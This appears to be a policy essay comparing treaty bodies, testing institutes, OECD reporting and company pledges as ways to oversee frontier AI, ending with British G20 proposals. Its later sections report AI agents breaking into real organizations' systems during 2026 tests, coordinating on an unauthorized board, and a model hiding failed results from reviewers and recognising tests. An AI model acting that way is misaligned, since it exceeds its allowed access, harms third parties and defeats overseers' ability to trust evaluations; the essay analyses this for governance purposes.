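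Nuclear inspection developed slowly. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA's founding statute took effect in July 1957. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Inspections began in the early 1960s, eight or nine years after Eisenhower's proposal. Agreements that covered all of a country's nuclear material came only in the 1970s, nearly twenty years after the proposal. Chemical weapons inspectors started work in 1997, after well over a decade of negotiation. An AI inspectorate proposed today would make its first visits around 2035 if it developed at the IAEA's pace.

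### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Governments can found a treaty body much faster than that if it doesn't inspect anyone. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Less than a year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026).

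The signatories to the WAICO agreement included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, China counted 38 founding members (Yicai, 2026). Iran signed the same summer it was refusing to let the IAEA see its uranium, which suggests that WAICO demands little of its members.

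The United States has not joined WAICO, and two Washington Examiner opinion articles, *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) and *China’s AI strength is growing as America stunts our own*, point to its absence and India's. The State Department has drafted a letter that would warn 35 countries against "duplicative initiatives", according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. The draft doesn't mention WAICO, but some countries belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led technology group, and Washington would presumably like them to choose. China appears to be the only WAICO member with leading frontier developers.

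Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Its functions are to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, help members build skills, coordinate their rules and technical standards, encourage open-source development, and work with the UN and other organizations. He lists no power to inspect a developer, demand information from one or penalize a member. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day adopt legally binding principles on AI, but nobody would check whether members followed them.

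WAICO's voting rules are stronger than its powers. Its Council, which includes every member, tries to reach consensus, but if that fails it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Two thirds of the membership must attend. If all 38 countries join, a meeting needs 26 of them, and 18 of those 26 could outvote the other eight. Even China would have no veto. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice, compared with three months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On paper, WAICO does fairly well on independence and durability, but it issues no findings that a veto could block, and a member can ignore it without withdrawing.

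WAICO's funding could become a problem if it ever took on oversight, because developers could help pay for the body overseeing them. Members pay annual contributions, but the Council can also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments, provided that it doesn't distort the organization's aims.

WAICO's founding agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it in an order published on 18 November, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). No third country seems to have followed by early December, so the agreement was probably still one ratification short. Magliveras worries that if WAICO starts work with only three members, two of them could hold a meeting and take decisions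 for a "world" organization.

Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, argues that many people misread WAICO as a body for setting norms. She says governance is only one of its purposes, alongside development and narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries in AI. It would therefore be unfair to call WAICO a failed inspectorate, and it may do useful work on the other two goals. But a government that wanted to oversee frontier AI would gain nothing from WAICO's treaty that it couldn't get from an informal group.

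### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, has written an AI treaty that imposes duties. It began studying the idea in 2019 and set up a drafting committee in 2022. The United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States were among the first to sign the treaty in September 2024, according to Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence*.

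The convention requires governments to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 of the text published by the Council of the EU requires governments only to "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the convention's purpose. Each government declares whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles to those companies or by taking other measures. Frontier developers are nearly all private companies, so the convention leaves most decisions about them to their home governments.

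The Council of Europe's AI convention exempts work that an overseer of frontier AI would need to see. It doesn't cover national defense, and governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also doesn't cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

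The members will meet regularly in a Conference of the Parties and report to it on what they have done. Each must also have a domestic mechanism to oversee compliance. The treaty has no international inspectors and no board that can find a country in violation. This is reasonable for a human rights treaty, because people whose rights an AI system has violated can often complain or go to court. But hardly anyone outside a developer would know if it had skipped a safety test on an unreleased model.

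The convention does not yet bind anyone. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe, and Magliveras found that no country had ratified it by August 2026. The European Commission's *ANNEXES to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) was part of a June 2025 proposal for the European Union to join the convention.

| Test | IAEA safeguards | WAICO | Council of Europe convention |
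|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Declare all nuclear material and keep it out of weapons | None that restricts AI | Protect rights when public bodies use AI; flexible for companies |
| Access | International inspectors | None | No international inspectors |
| Independence | The Board decides by majority | Two-thirds vote, but no findings | Governments report on themselves |
| Sanction | Possible, if the Security Council agrees | None | None |
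| Durability | Three months' notice to leave | A year's notice, once in force | Not in force |

### An "IAEA for AI"

Belfield argues in detail for a real inspectorate, which he calls the International AI Agency. Like the IAEA, it would write safety standards, check that countries and companies follow them, and help members share the technology's benefits. Sharing the benefits matters because many countries joined the IAEA for help with nuclear power, not because they wanted inspectors. Belfield thinks access to AI models and computing power could attract members in the same way.

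He argues that frontier AI is in some ways easier to monitor than nuclear material. Developers train their largest models in huge data centers that are hard to hide. If the trends of 2024 continued, he wrote, a single training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply. An agency could focus on the five to ten biggest companies. The supply chain is also more concentrated. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

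Belfield would have auditors begin with remote checks and visit data centers later. In one remote method he describes, auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that replies late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing. Countries would have a reason to accept these inspections, because those without a regulatory system that the agency had certified could not import advanced chips.

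Critics object that governments don't agree about the danger of AI the way they did about nuclear weapons in 1957, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA is a failure. Belfield replies that testing will produce the evidence governments need to agree, and that most assessments judge the IAEA a success. He is mostly right about the IAEA. Since it widened its methods after Iraq, its worst failures have come more from what governments did with its findings than from what inspectors missed.

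The objection about software is harder to answer. Belfield says that inspectors can monitor a model's training, which is tangible even though the finished model is not. But it is much less clear what they should count. A data center with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the operator's records explain 97% of that time, about 2.2 million chip-hours are unaccounted for. At ordinary efficiency, that is enough for roughly 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or about 15% of Belfield's figure for training GPT-4, a leading OpenAI model from 2023.

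An inspector knows what a country could do with 8 kg of missing plutonium, and that will be the same in 20 years. Neither is true of 2.2 million missing chip-hours. They might have gone to harmless customer requests that someone forgot to log, or they might be enough to strip the safeguards from an existing model. As algorithms improve, developers also need less computing power for the same capability, so any fixed limit becomes too loose. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

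Accounting would also work less well for AI, because copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and so doesn't create the gap in the accounts that moving plutonium to a secret site does. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to rely more on the methods that the IAEA added after Iraq, such as looking for undeclared work. It would also have to test the models themselves, which requires more skill than checking seals and would make developers worry much more about their secrets. Belfield says that the agency would need pilot projects to find methods that don't leak information.

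An inspectorate is still possible, and counting chips could reveal a very large secret training run. Belfield expects the agency to take years or decades to build. Its first stages would rely on national testing institutes and summits, so even this plan for a formal agency starts with informal cooperation.

But his incentive has the same gap as export controls. American companies design the most advanced chips, so the United States could refuse inspection and keep its supply. The Non-Proliferation Treaty handled a similar problem by letting the five nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI treaty that gave the United States and China the same choice would exempt most of the companies it was meant to oversee.

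## AI testing institutes and company reporting

Governments already cooperate informally on frontier AI. Nine countries and the European Union run a network of testing institutes, and the OECD publishes reports in which companies describe their own safety practices. Developers have also made several sets of promises. Almost all of this depends on the companies' consent. When models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems during tests in the summer of 2026, the companies, their contractors and one national institute found and disclosed the break-ins, and the international arrangements seem to have contributed almost nothing.

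### A network of testers

Britain founded the first government AI safety institute in 2023, and other countries soon copied it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments stated their intention to cooperate on AI safety science. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of that statement and first met in San Francisco that November, according to EOC's *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, home to most of the leading developers outside the United States, is not a member.

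The network's members send technical officials, so it looks more like the Basel Committee and is not quite an informal body in Vabulas and Snidal's sense. But Basel's members include supervisors who can give banks orders, whereas most of the testing institutes do not regulate anyone.

In December 2025 the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* that the change reflected a "re-focus" of its priorities. Britain became the network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes this as a role in shaping the network's work on measurement. The role does not give Britain authority over the other members.

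The American description of the network's purpose has changed more than the network's name. NIST is the American standards agency that houses the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At the network's launch, NIST's *FACT SHEET* referred to a scientific basis for "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI innovation". By February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) listed the aims of American participation as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence", and said the US institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The network survived a change of president in its most important member, but with a narrower purpose. An institute with those instructions would find it hard to support an adverse finding against an American company.

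### What the joint tests measured

The network has run three joint testing exercises, all mainly about how to test. The first, in late 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. American, British and Singaporean teams gave it the same public tests and compared their scores, as Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes.

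The scores differed more than they should have. On a set of school math problems, Singapore's team got 89.9% and the American team about 96%. When the teams shared their code, they found that the gap came from limits on the length of the model's answers and from how the software read them. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On a reading test, the model scored 73.3 for the British team, 77.5 for Singapore's and 82.7 for the American team, which had put more work into its instructions and told the model to reason step by step. If a law had set the pass mark at 80, the model would have passed only in the American team's test.

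This is useful to know before anyone writes such a law, because a developer that disputes a bad result will look for this kind of discrepancy, and a regulator needs an agreed method to answer it.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 across ten languages. Human reviewers found that automated graders made mistakes, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The organizers warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system was "safe or appropriate for release" (Singapore AISI, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025).

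*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the third and largest exercise, which tested agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the part that tested two models in nine languages on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests that an agent could handle unsafely, for instance by posting a file that contained a password. The tools were simulated, so failures did no real damage. Human reviewers then read the record of each agent's actions and marked it as a pass or a fail.

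Even in their best languages, the two agents passed only about 57% and 35% of the tasks, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the previous exercise, which tested conversation, pass rates reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the drop is only suggestive. The network also tried using other models as judges, but they disagreed with the human reviewers on 23% to 28% of tasks and were usually more lenient.

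Britain led a second part, on cybersecurity. The test environment had faults in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. More capable models would probably have worked around the faults, but the scores may still understate what the tested models could do.

The report calls the tested models A, B, E and F. A buyer can therefore learn that a model failed most of its safety tasks in every language, but not which model it was. Anonymity makes sense for research on methods, and it may have made the members more willing to take part, but it also means a bad result has no consequences for the developer. The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not listed among the participants in the third.

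In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document. It is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model, and keep records, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Orchestration theory would predict roughly this track record.

### Who gets to see unreleased models

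The joint exercises relied largely on open models, which need no special access. Individual institutes have gained much more access through their own arrangements with developers. The American and British institutes both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, as MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes first joint test results* (2024) reported. Their tests were separate but complementary.

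AISI has since tested models that the public cannot use. In May 2026 it published results for a new version of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic was holding back from general release. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the model completed both of the institute's simulated computer networks, including the second, which no model had completed before. The institute can also test models with some of the developer's safety filters switched off, which shows what the models could do for someone who got past those filters.

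This access is significant, as few inspectors in any field see a product so early. But AISI gets it as what it calls a "trusted testing partner", and developers can end that partnership. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, noted that Britain seemed to be leaning away from forcing developers to submit their models. Of the network's members, the European Commission has the clearest legal powers over developers, but those powers come from the EU's AI Act, not from the network.

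Voluntary access also lets the developer choose what to show. An institute can report on the model it receives, but it can't reliably find out whether the company's own staff are using a stronger one. Access for one institute also doesn't extend to the others. For example, the fact that British officials tested Mythos doesn't entitle Kenya's officials to test it.

### The Hiroshima reports

The G7's scheme for company reporting is orchestration in its simplest form, with the G7 as orchestrator, the OECD as intermediary and AI developers as the target. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 wrote the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. The G7 has no staff to follow up on it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 called on the OECD to find ways to monitor how companies apply the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the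 OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024).

The OECD launched its reporting framework in February 2025. Companies use it to describe how they assess risks, report incidents and share information, among other practices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). At the launch, thirteen companies committed to take part, and the first round produced reports from 19 organizations, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. That was little more than a year after the G7 made its request. The IAEA took several times as long to begin inspections, though it had a much harder job.

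In May 2026 the OECD (2026) introduced a simpler version aimed partly at smaller firms, with different questions for companies that develop models and companies that only use them. It has attracted smaller firms. By late November 2026 the OECD had listed 60 reports from about 44 organizations, including two from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had each filed in both years, and apparently Google had too. But Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Mistral had not filed, and neither had any Chinese developer.

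Some companies have also not reported as promised. By May 2026, more than 50 organizations, including Mistral and Amazon, had pledged to report under the new version. Six months later, Mistral had not filed a report, and Amazon's only report was from October 2025. Nine of the 25 organizations that reported in 2025 had not reported again in 2026. These nine may be late, since the OECD only invites yearly updates, but companies face no consequences if they never send one.

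The OECD's website warns that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what companies submit. Participants can receive recognition under a brand named after the Hiroshima process, but the OECD says that this neither endorses their practices nor certifies that they follow the process's code of conduct. These disclaimers reduce the risk of whitewashing, but only if customers and politicians read them.

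The reports still have some value. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), who assessed the first round, call the framework a significant advance and found that companies benefited internally from documenting their practices. Journalists and regulators can also quote a published answer if it turns out to be false. The OECD plans to analyze the new reports together, which could show where practices differ, but none of this would uncover a risk that a company had left out.

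The OECD could do more than the G7 has asked of it, which is to monitor voluntary use of a voluntary code. It has a permanent staff and runs demanding peer reviews of governments in other fields, such as foreign bribery. Governments could ask it to compare a sample of reports with companies' internal records, but they would need either the companies' consent or a law that gave someone the right to see those records.

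### The end of a separate partnership

The OECD has also absorbed an earlier informal AI group, the Global Partnership on AI. Canada and France led its creation in 2020, with 15 founding members and a small secretariat at the OECD. Its experts studied subjects such as responsible AI and the future of work. In July 2024 its members agreed to merge it with the OECD's own AI program. The combined partnership kept the name and had 44 member countries, including non-OECD countries such as India and Brazil.

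Under Vabulas and Snidal's method, this would not count as a death, because a successor continued the work. Yet the group lasted only four years as a separate organization, and it had borrowed its secretariat from the treaty body that absorbed it. This was a fairly good outcome for a research forum, since its members kept their meetings and gained a larger staff. An oversight body would have more to lose, because its new host might not want to accuse anyone.

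### Company pledges

Companies have also made promises directly to governments. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company was to set thresholds in its framework above which it would consider a risk intolerable. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

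That last promise would be a strong restraint if outsiders could enforce it. By late 2025 about a dozen developers had published frameworks, but several of the companies that had made the promise had not. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but they would struggle to show that it had broken the more important promise. Each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, and can rewrite the framework when it becomes inconvenient.

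The newest pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles, is less demanding. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the principles followed on 4 December. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part. The principles call for human accountability and "prudence at the frontier", but their aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system", according to *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) from the Ditchley Foundation, the charity that ran the talks.

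It isn't clear which companies have signed the principles. LaCasse names several signatories in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but Faisal (2026) says in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that the principles have no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. It is hard to show that a company has broken a commitment when it is unclear whether the company made it.

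The White House commitments are more specific. In September 2026, leading developers committed to set up internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluations by 31 December, and to have internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. An observer will be able to tell whether a company met those deadlines. LaCasse describes them as binding but adds that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses them.

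| Test | Institute network | Hiroshima reporting | Company pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | None on developers | None; companies choose to report | Promises with no legal force |
| Access | Individual institutes, if the developer agrees | Only what the company writes | Whatever the company allows |
| Independence | No findings about named frontier developers | The OECD publishes answers unchecked | Companies mostly judge themselves |
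| Sanction | None | None | Bad publicity |
| Durability | Survived a change of US president with a narrower purpose | Has continued under four G7 presidencies | Companies can revise or abandon them |

### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted several days. Thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

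The news prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, and it found that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations, as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reported. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The test systems were in fact connected because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The three organizations had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic had reached only two of them when it made the cases public, according to ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*. Without Anthropic's review, the break-ins would quite possibly never have been discovered.

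A few days later, OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a company that tests models for both developers, had found another case. OpenAI's models had received internet access by mistake and broken into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company in the test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

The fourth case happened at AISI, the institute that coordinates the international network. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, but the behavior had begun three days earlier. AISI found that no harm resulted,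 partly because a volunteer on a software project had refused a malicious change.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the incident to the institute's deliberate decision to give the agents internet access and its failure to revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. The institute had no system for watching the agents as they worked, so its general security monitoring caught the problem only afterwards. The UK institute is probably among the world's most capable government testers, so others could easily make the same mistakes.

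| Case | Who found or disclosed it | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it | OpenAI and three outside researchers |
| Anthropic models, three organizations | Anthropic found and disclosed it | Anthropic and Irregular |
| OpenAI models, a real website | Irregular found it; OpenAI disclosed it | OpenAI and Irregular |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models at AISI | AISI found and disclosed it | AISI, with an outside review planned |

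The most independent investigation was the one at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work there by two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. OpenAI deserves some credit for letting them in, but it could have refused.

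Six days is also a short time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a thorough investigation would require investigators to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. A company has good commercial reasons to refuse much of that. The other inquiries were even less independent, since Irregular was examining tests it had helped run.

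The clearest international record of these events is an entry in the OECD's online incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026). The entry is an AI-generated summary and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. AISI does not mention the network it coordinates in the account of its own incident. It turned to METR for an outside review, although the network's nine other members could in principle have supplied experts, as FATF members do when they assess one another. The network's new guidance, completed that same month, focused on getting accurate results from tests, and containment was not a main subject.

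The companies and AISI disclosed these cases fairly quickly with no international duty to do so, which counts in favor of voluntary transparency. But the disclosed cases are little help in estimating how often a developer finds something similar and keeps quiet, or never looks. Anthropic found its three victims because OpenAI had gone public first. If developers had to tell every institute in the network about a serious incident within days, searches like Anthropic's would not depend on one company's decision to publish. The network could write the reporting rules, but it would take a law to make companies follow them.

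*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) defends this scattered system against proposals for an "IAEA for AI". It argues that AI changes too quickly for one central body, and that many overlapping groups can try different approaches and cover for one another when one fails. It cites the internet, which works without a central governing body. The summer's events partly support this argument, because one developer's disclosure led another to check its records, and outside researchers were available at short notice.

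But overlapping groups can make up for one another's gaps only if at least one has the right to investigate without an invitation, and in this case none did. The internet comparison is also weaker than it seems. The internet's shared protocols need little outside enforcement because a computer that ignores them cannot communicate with the others. A developer that ignores the network's testing guidance can still train and use its next model.

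## The G20, the G7 and the UN on frontier AI in 2026

Britain takes over the G20 presidency at the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December 2026, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree on safeguards for frontier AI within the following year. His "Manchester Compact" is a current attempt at orchestration, since he is not asking for a treaty or a new agency. In early December it consisted of four principles and a promise of draft standards, and it imposed no duties on developers. It also needs support from governments that want very different things. Leaders and ministers had issued three main texts on AI since September, and the only one that both the United States and China had endorsed, the Carolina Principles, advises against new regulatory bodies.

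### Four guardrails

On 30 November, Burnham presented his principles, which he calls guardrails, to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. The table follows the wording in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

| Guardrail | What Burnham wants | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | How a developer would prove this |
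| Transparency | Developers share what they know about risks and report incidents quickly | What counts as an incident, who hears about it, and how soon |
| Independent checks | Outside experts can check how developers manage risks | Who chooses the experts, and whether they see unreleased models |
| AI for good | AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors can't get it | Whether this restricts models that anyone can download |

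No developer could meet the first guardrail today if governments took it literally. The day before, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors of AISI, Britain's testing institute, had written to Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). A workable standard would have to concentrate on the guardrail's other half, noticing trouble and stepping in. A developer can at least show an inspector that its shutdown procedure works in a drill, though this doesn't prove much about a model that behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

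The third guardrail could turn out to be the most important. Burnham told the committee that independent experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). AISI currently tests the models that companies agree to show it, but an expert working inside a company could notice a stronger model that nobody had submitted. American bank supervisors already station examiners at the largest banks, so the idea has a precedent. However, a bank can't remove its examiners, and nobody has explained what would stop a developer from doing so. The official summary of the guardrails omits the phrase about embedding, which suggests that the government hasn't settled on the idea.

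The compact's only standard so far for incident reports is that developers be "quick". Britain's own Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is more precise. It would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and it would raise the fines for those that don't comply.

The last guardrail obscures a disagreement about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Burnham said developers should concentrate their models in the hands of good actors. A company can't do that once it has published the weights, and several leading Chinese developers publish theirs. A strict version of the guardrail would therefore affect Chinese companies most, and a loose version would exempt a large share of the world's capable models.

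### The letter of 29 November

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) gave Burnham his reason to hurry, warning that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued the work its research agents did in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding stock.

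The directors concluded that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", although they called this highly uncertain. They said AI systems would speed up development by taking over more of the work, while people would become less able to monitor those systems, and each change would make the other worse. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that AISI sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

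AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra illustrate the problem. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers and suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. It also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed. When it could read the chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before answering), that share rose to 51%, although one would hope that more evidence would help a reviewer catch more violations.

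Under any compact, an overseer that relies on AI reviewers to keep up with AI developers may miss a good deal, and one that relies on test results has to allow for models that can recognize a test. The letter also strengthens the case for looking at internal use, because a model can help build its successor before the company releases anything. None of the four guardrails mentions internal use, although an embedded expert could see it.

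The timing is also awkward. Anthropic's figure went from under 1% to 26% in six months, but the leaders will not meet until a year after Burnham announced the guardrails, on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026).

### Orchestrator, intermediary and targets

The G20 would be the orchestrator, with Britain in the chair. The targets are AI developers and, in practice, the governments that would have to write any standards into law. The intermediary is harder to identify. Burnham has asked AISI to publish details of new international standards "for discussion" before the Miami meeting. He has also offered AISI's help to other countries and independent evaluations of their models to companies.

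AISI has the skill and the money for this. The latest British budget put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defenses and the protection of public services, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review. So the G20 would avoid the usual weakness of orchestration, which is relying on an intermediary that is willing but incapable.

AISI is part of a British government department, so Britain can give it orders. That means AISI isn't an intermediary for Britain, and the other G20 members would be relying on an agency that one of them controls. The Basel Committee faces less suspicion because its members write the standards together. AISI's standards would probably have a better chance of being accepted if the international network of testing institutes adopted them as its own. The United States belongs to that network but China doesn't, so Britain would have to bring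 China in some other way.

Burnham has asked the target companies to be transparent but has not required it. Liam Byrne, a member of Parliament whose committee had published a report on AI safety two weeks earlier, pressed him on whether the companies would accept the guardrails. Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to leading labs, including Anthropic, and that some people there had said intervention was needed. That is encouraging, but a company can sincerely want rules for the whole industry and still withhold evidence that embarrasses it.

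Britain could legislate for developers on its own territory without an international agreement. The government instead wants an agreement first and dedicated AI legislation later, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), which also notes pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. A reasonable argument for this order is that a shared standard eases the fear of foreign competition, which led Britain and the EU to delay their bank rules. But the talks could become the reason for not legislating. If they produce only a statement of principles, Britain will have gone a year without international or domestic rules.

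### The American position

On 1 September 2026 the United States urged the G20 not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The Carolina Principles, which favor flexible governance, followed the next day.

The administration had given its reasons in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It complained that many international efforts promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of them. The complaint about vagueness is fair, as the Hiroshima reports show, but vagueness is a reason to write better rules. The American government also has a motive it mentions less often, which is that an international overseer would spend much of its time investigating American companies, because most leading developers are American.

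The American position still leaves Britain some room. Advice against new bodies doesn't rule out giving more work to existing ones, and Burnham has been careful to propose no new institution. He described his principles as the start of a conversation about global guardrails, "to use President Trump's phrase". The White House has also asked American developers to arrange outside evaluations, so it doesn't object to all outside checks. It presumably objects to checks it doesn't control, and a compact could accommodate that by leaving each government to oversee the developers on its own territory. This would make oversight less independent, since the government responsible for making a finding would also have the most to lose from it.

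### China's position

China's stated position is almost the opposite. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussions within the UN on "an international institution to govern AI". It also calls for AI to remain under human control and for developers to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. Burnham could include most of these provisions in his compact without changing his guardrails.

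The same document emphasizes national sovereignty and opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. It doesn't offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese developers, and the organization China has since founded in Shanghai has no power to inspect anyone. China may be willing to accept an institution partly because it expects it to demand little. Britain could find out with fairly little effort by asking whether China would let outside experts test one unreleased model.

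### The call for a new institution

The leaders who signed the September call, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, want companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organizations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also want UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

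The wording is weaker than the headlines suggest. "Mandatory" appears in the request to companies, but a company can change a testing policy it sets for itself. To make testing legally binding, the signatories would have to pass laws, which they don't promise to do. An institution that "enables" verification might send inspectors or only publish methods for others to use. The leaders also don't define the thresholds. Somebody would have to notice when a model crossed one, possibly months before its release, so even convening states requires access to developers' internal work.

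Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. France seems to have joined only after that. Five G20 countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye) were on the first list of signatories. Almost none of the signatories host a leading frontier developer.

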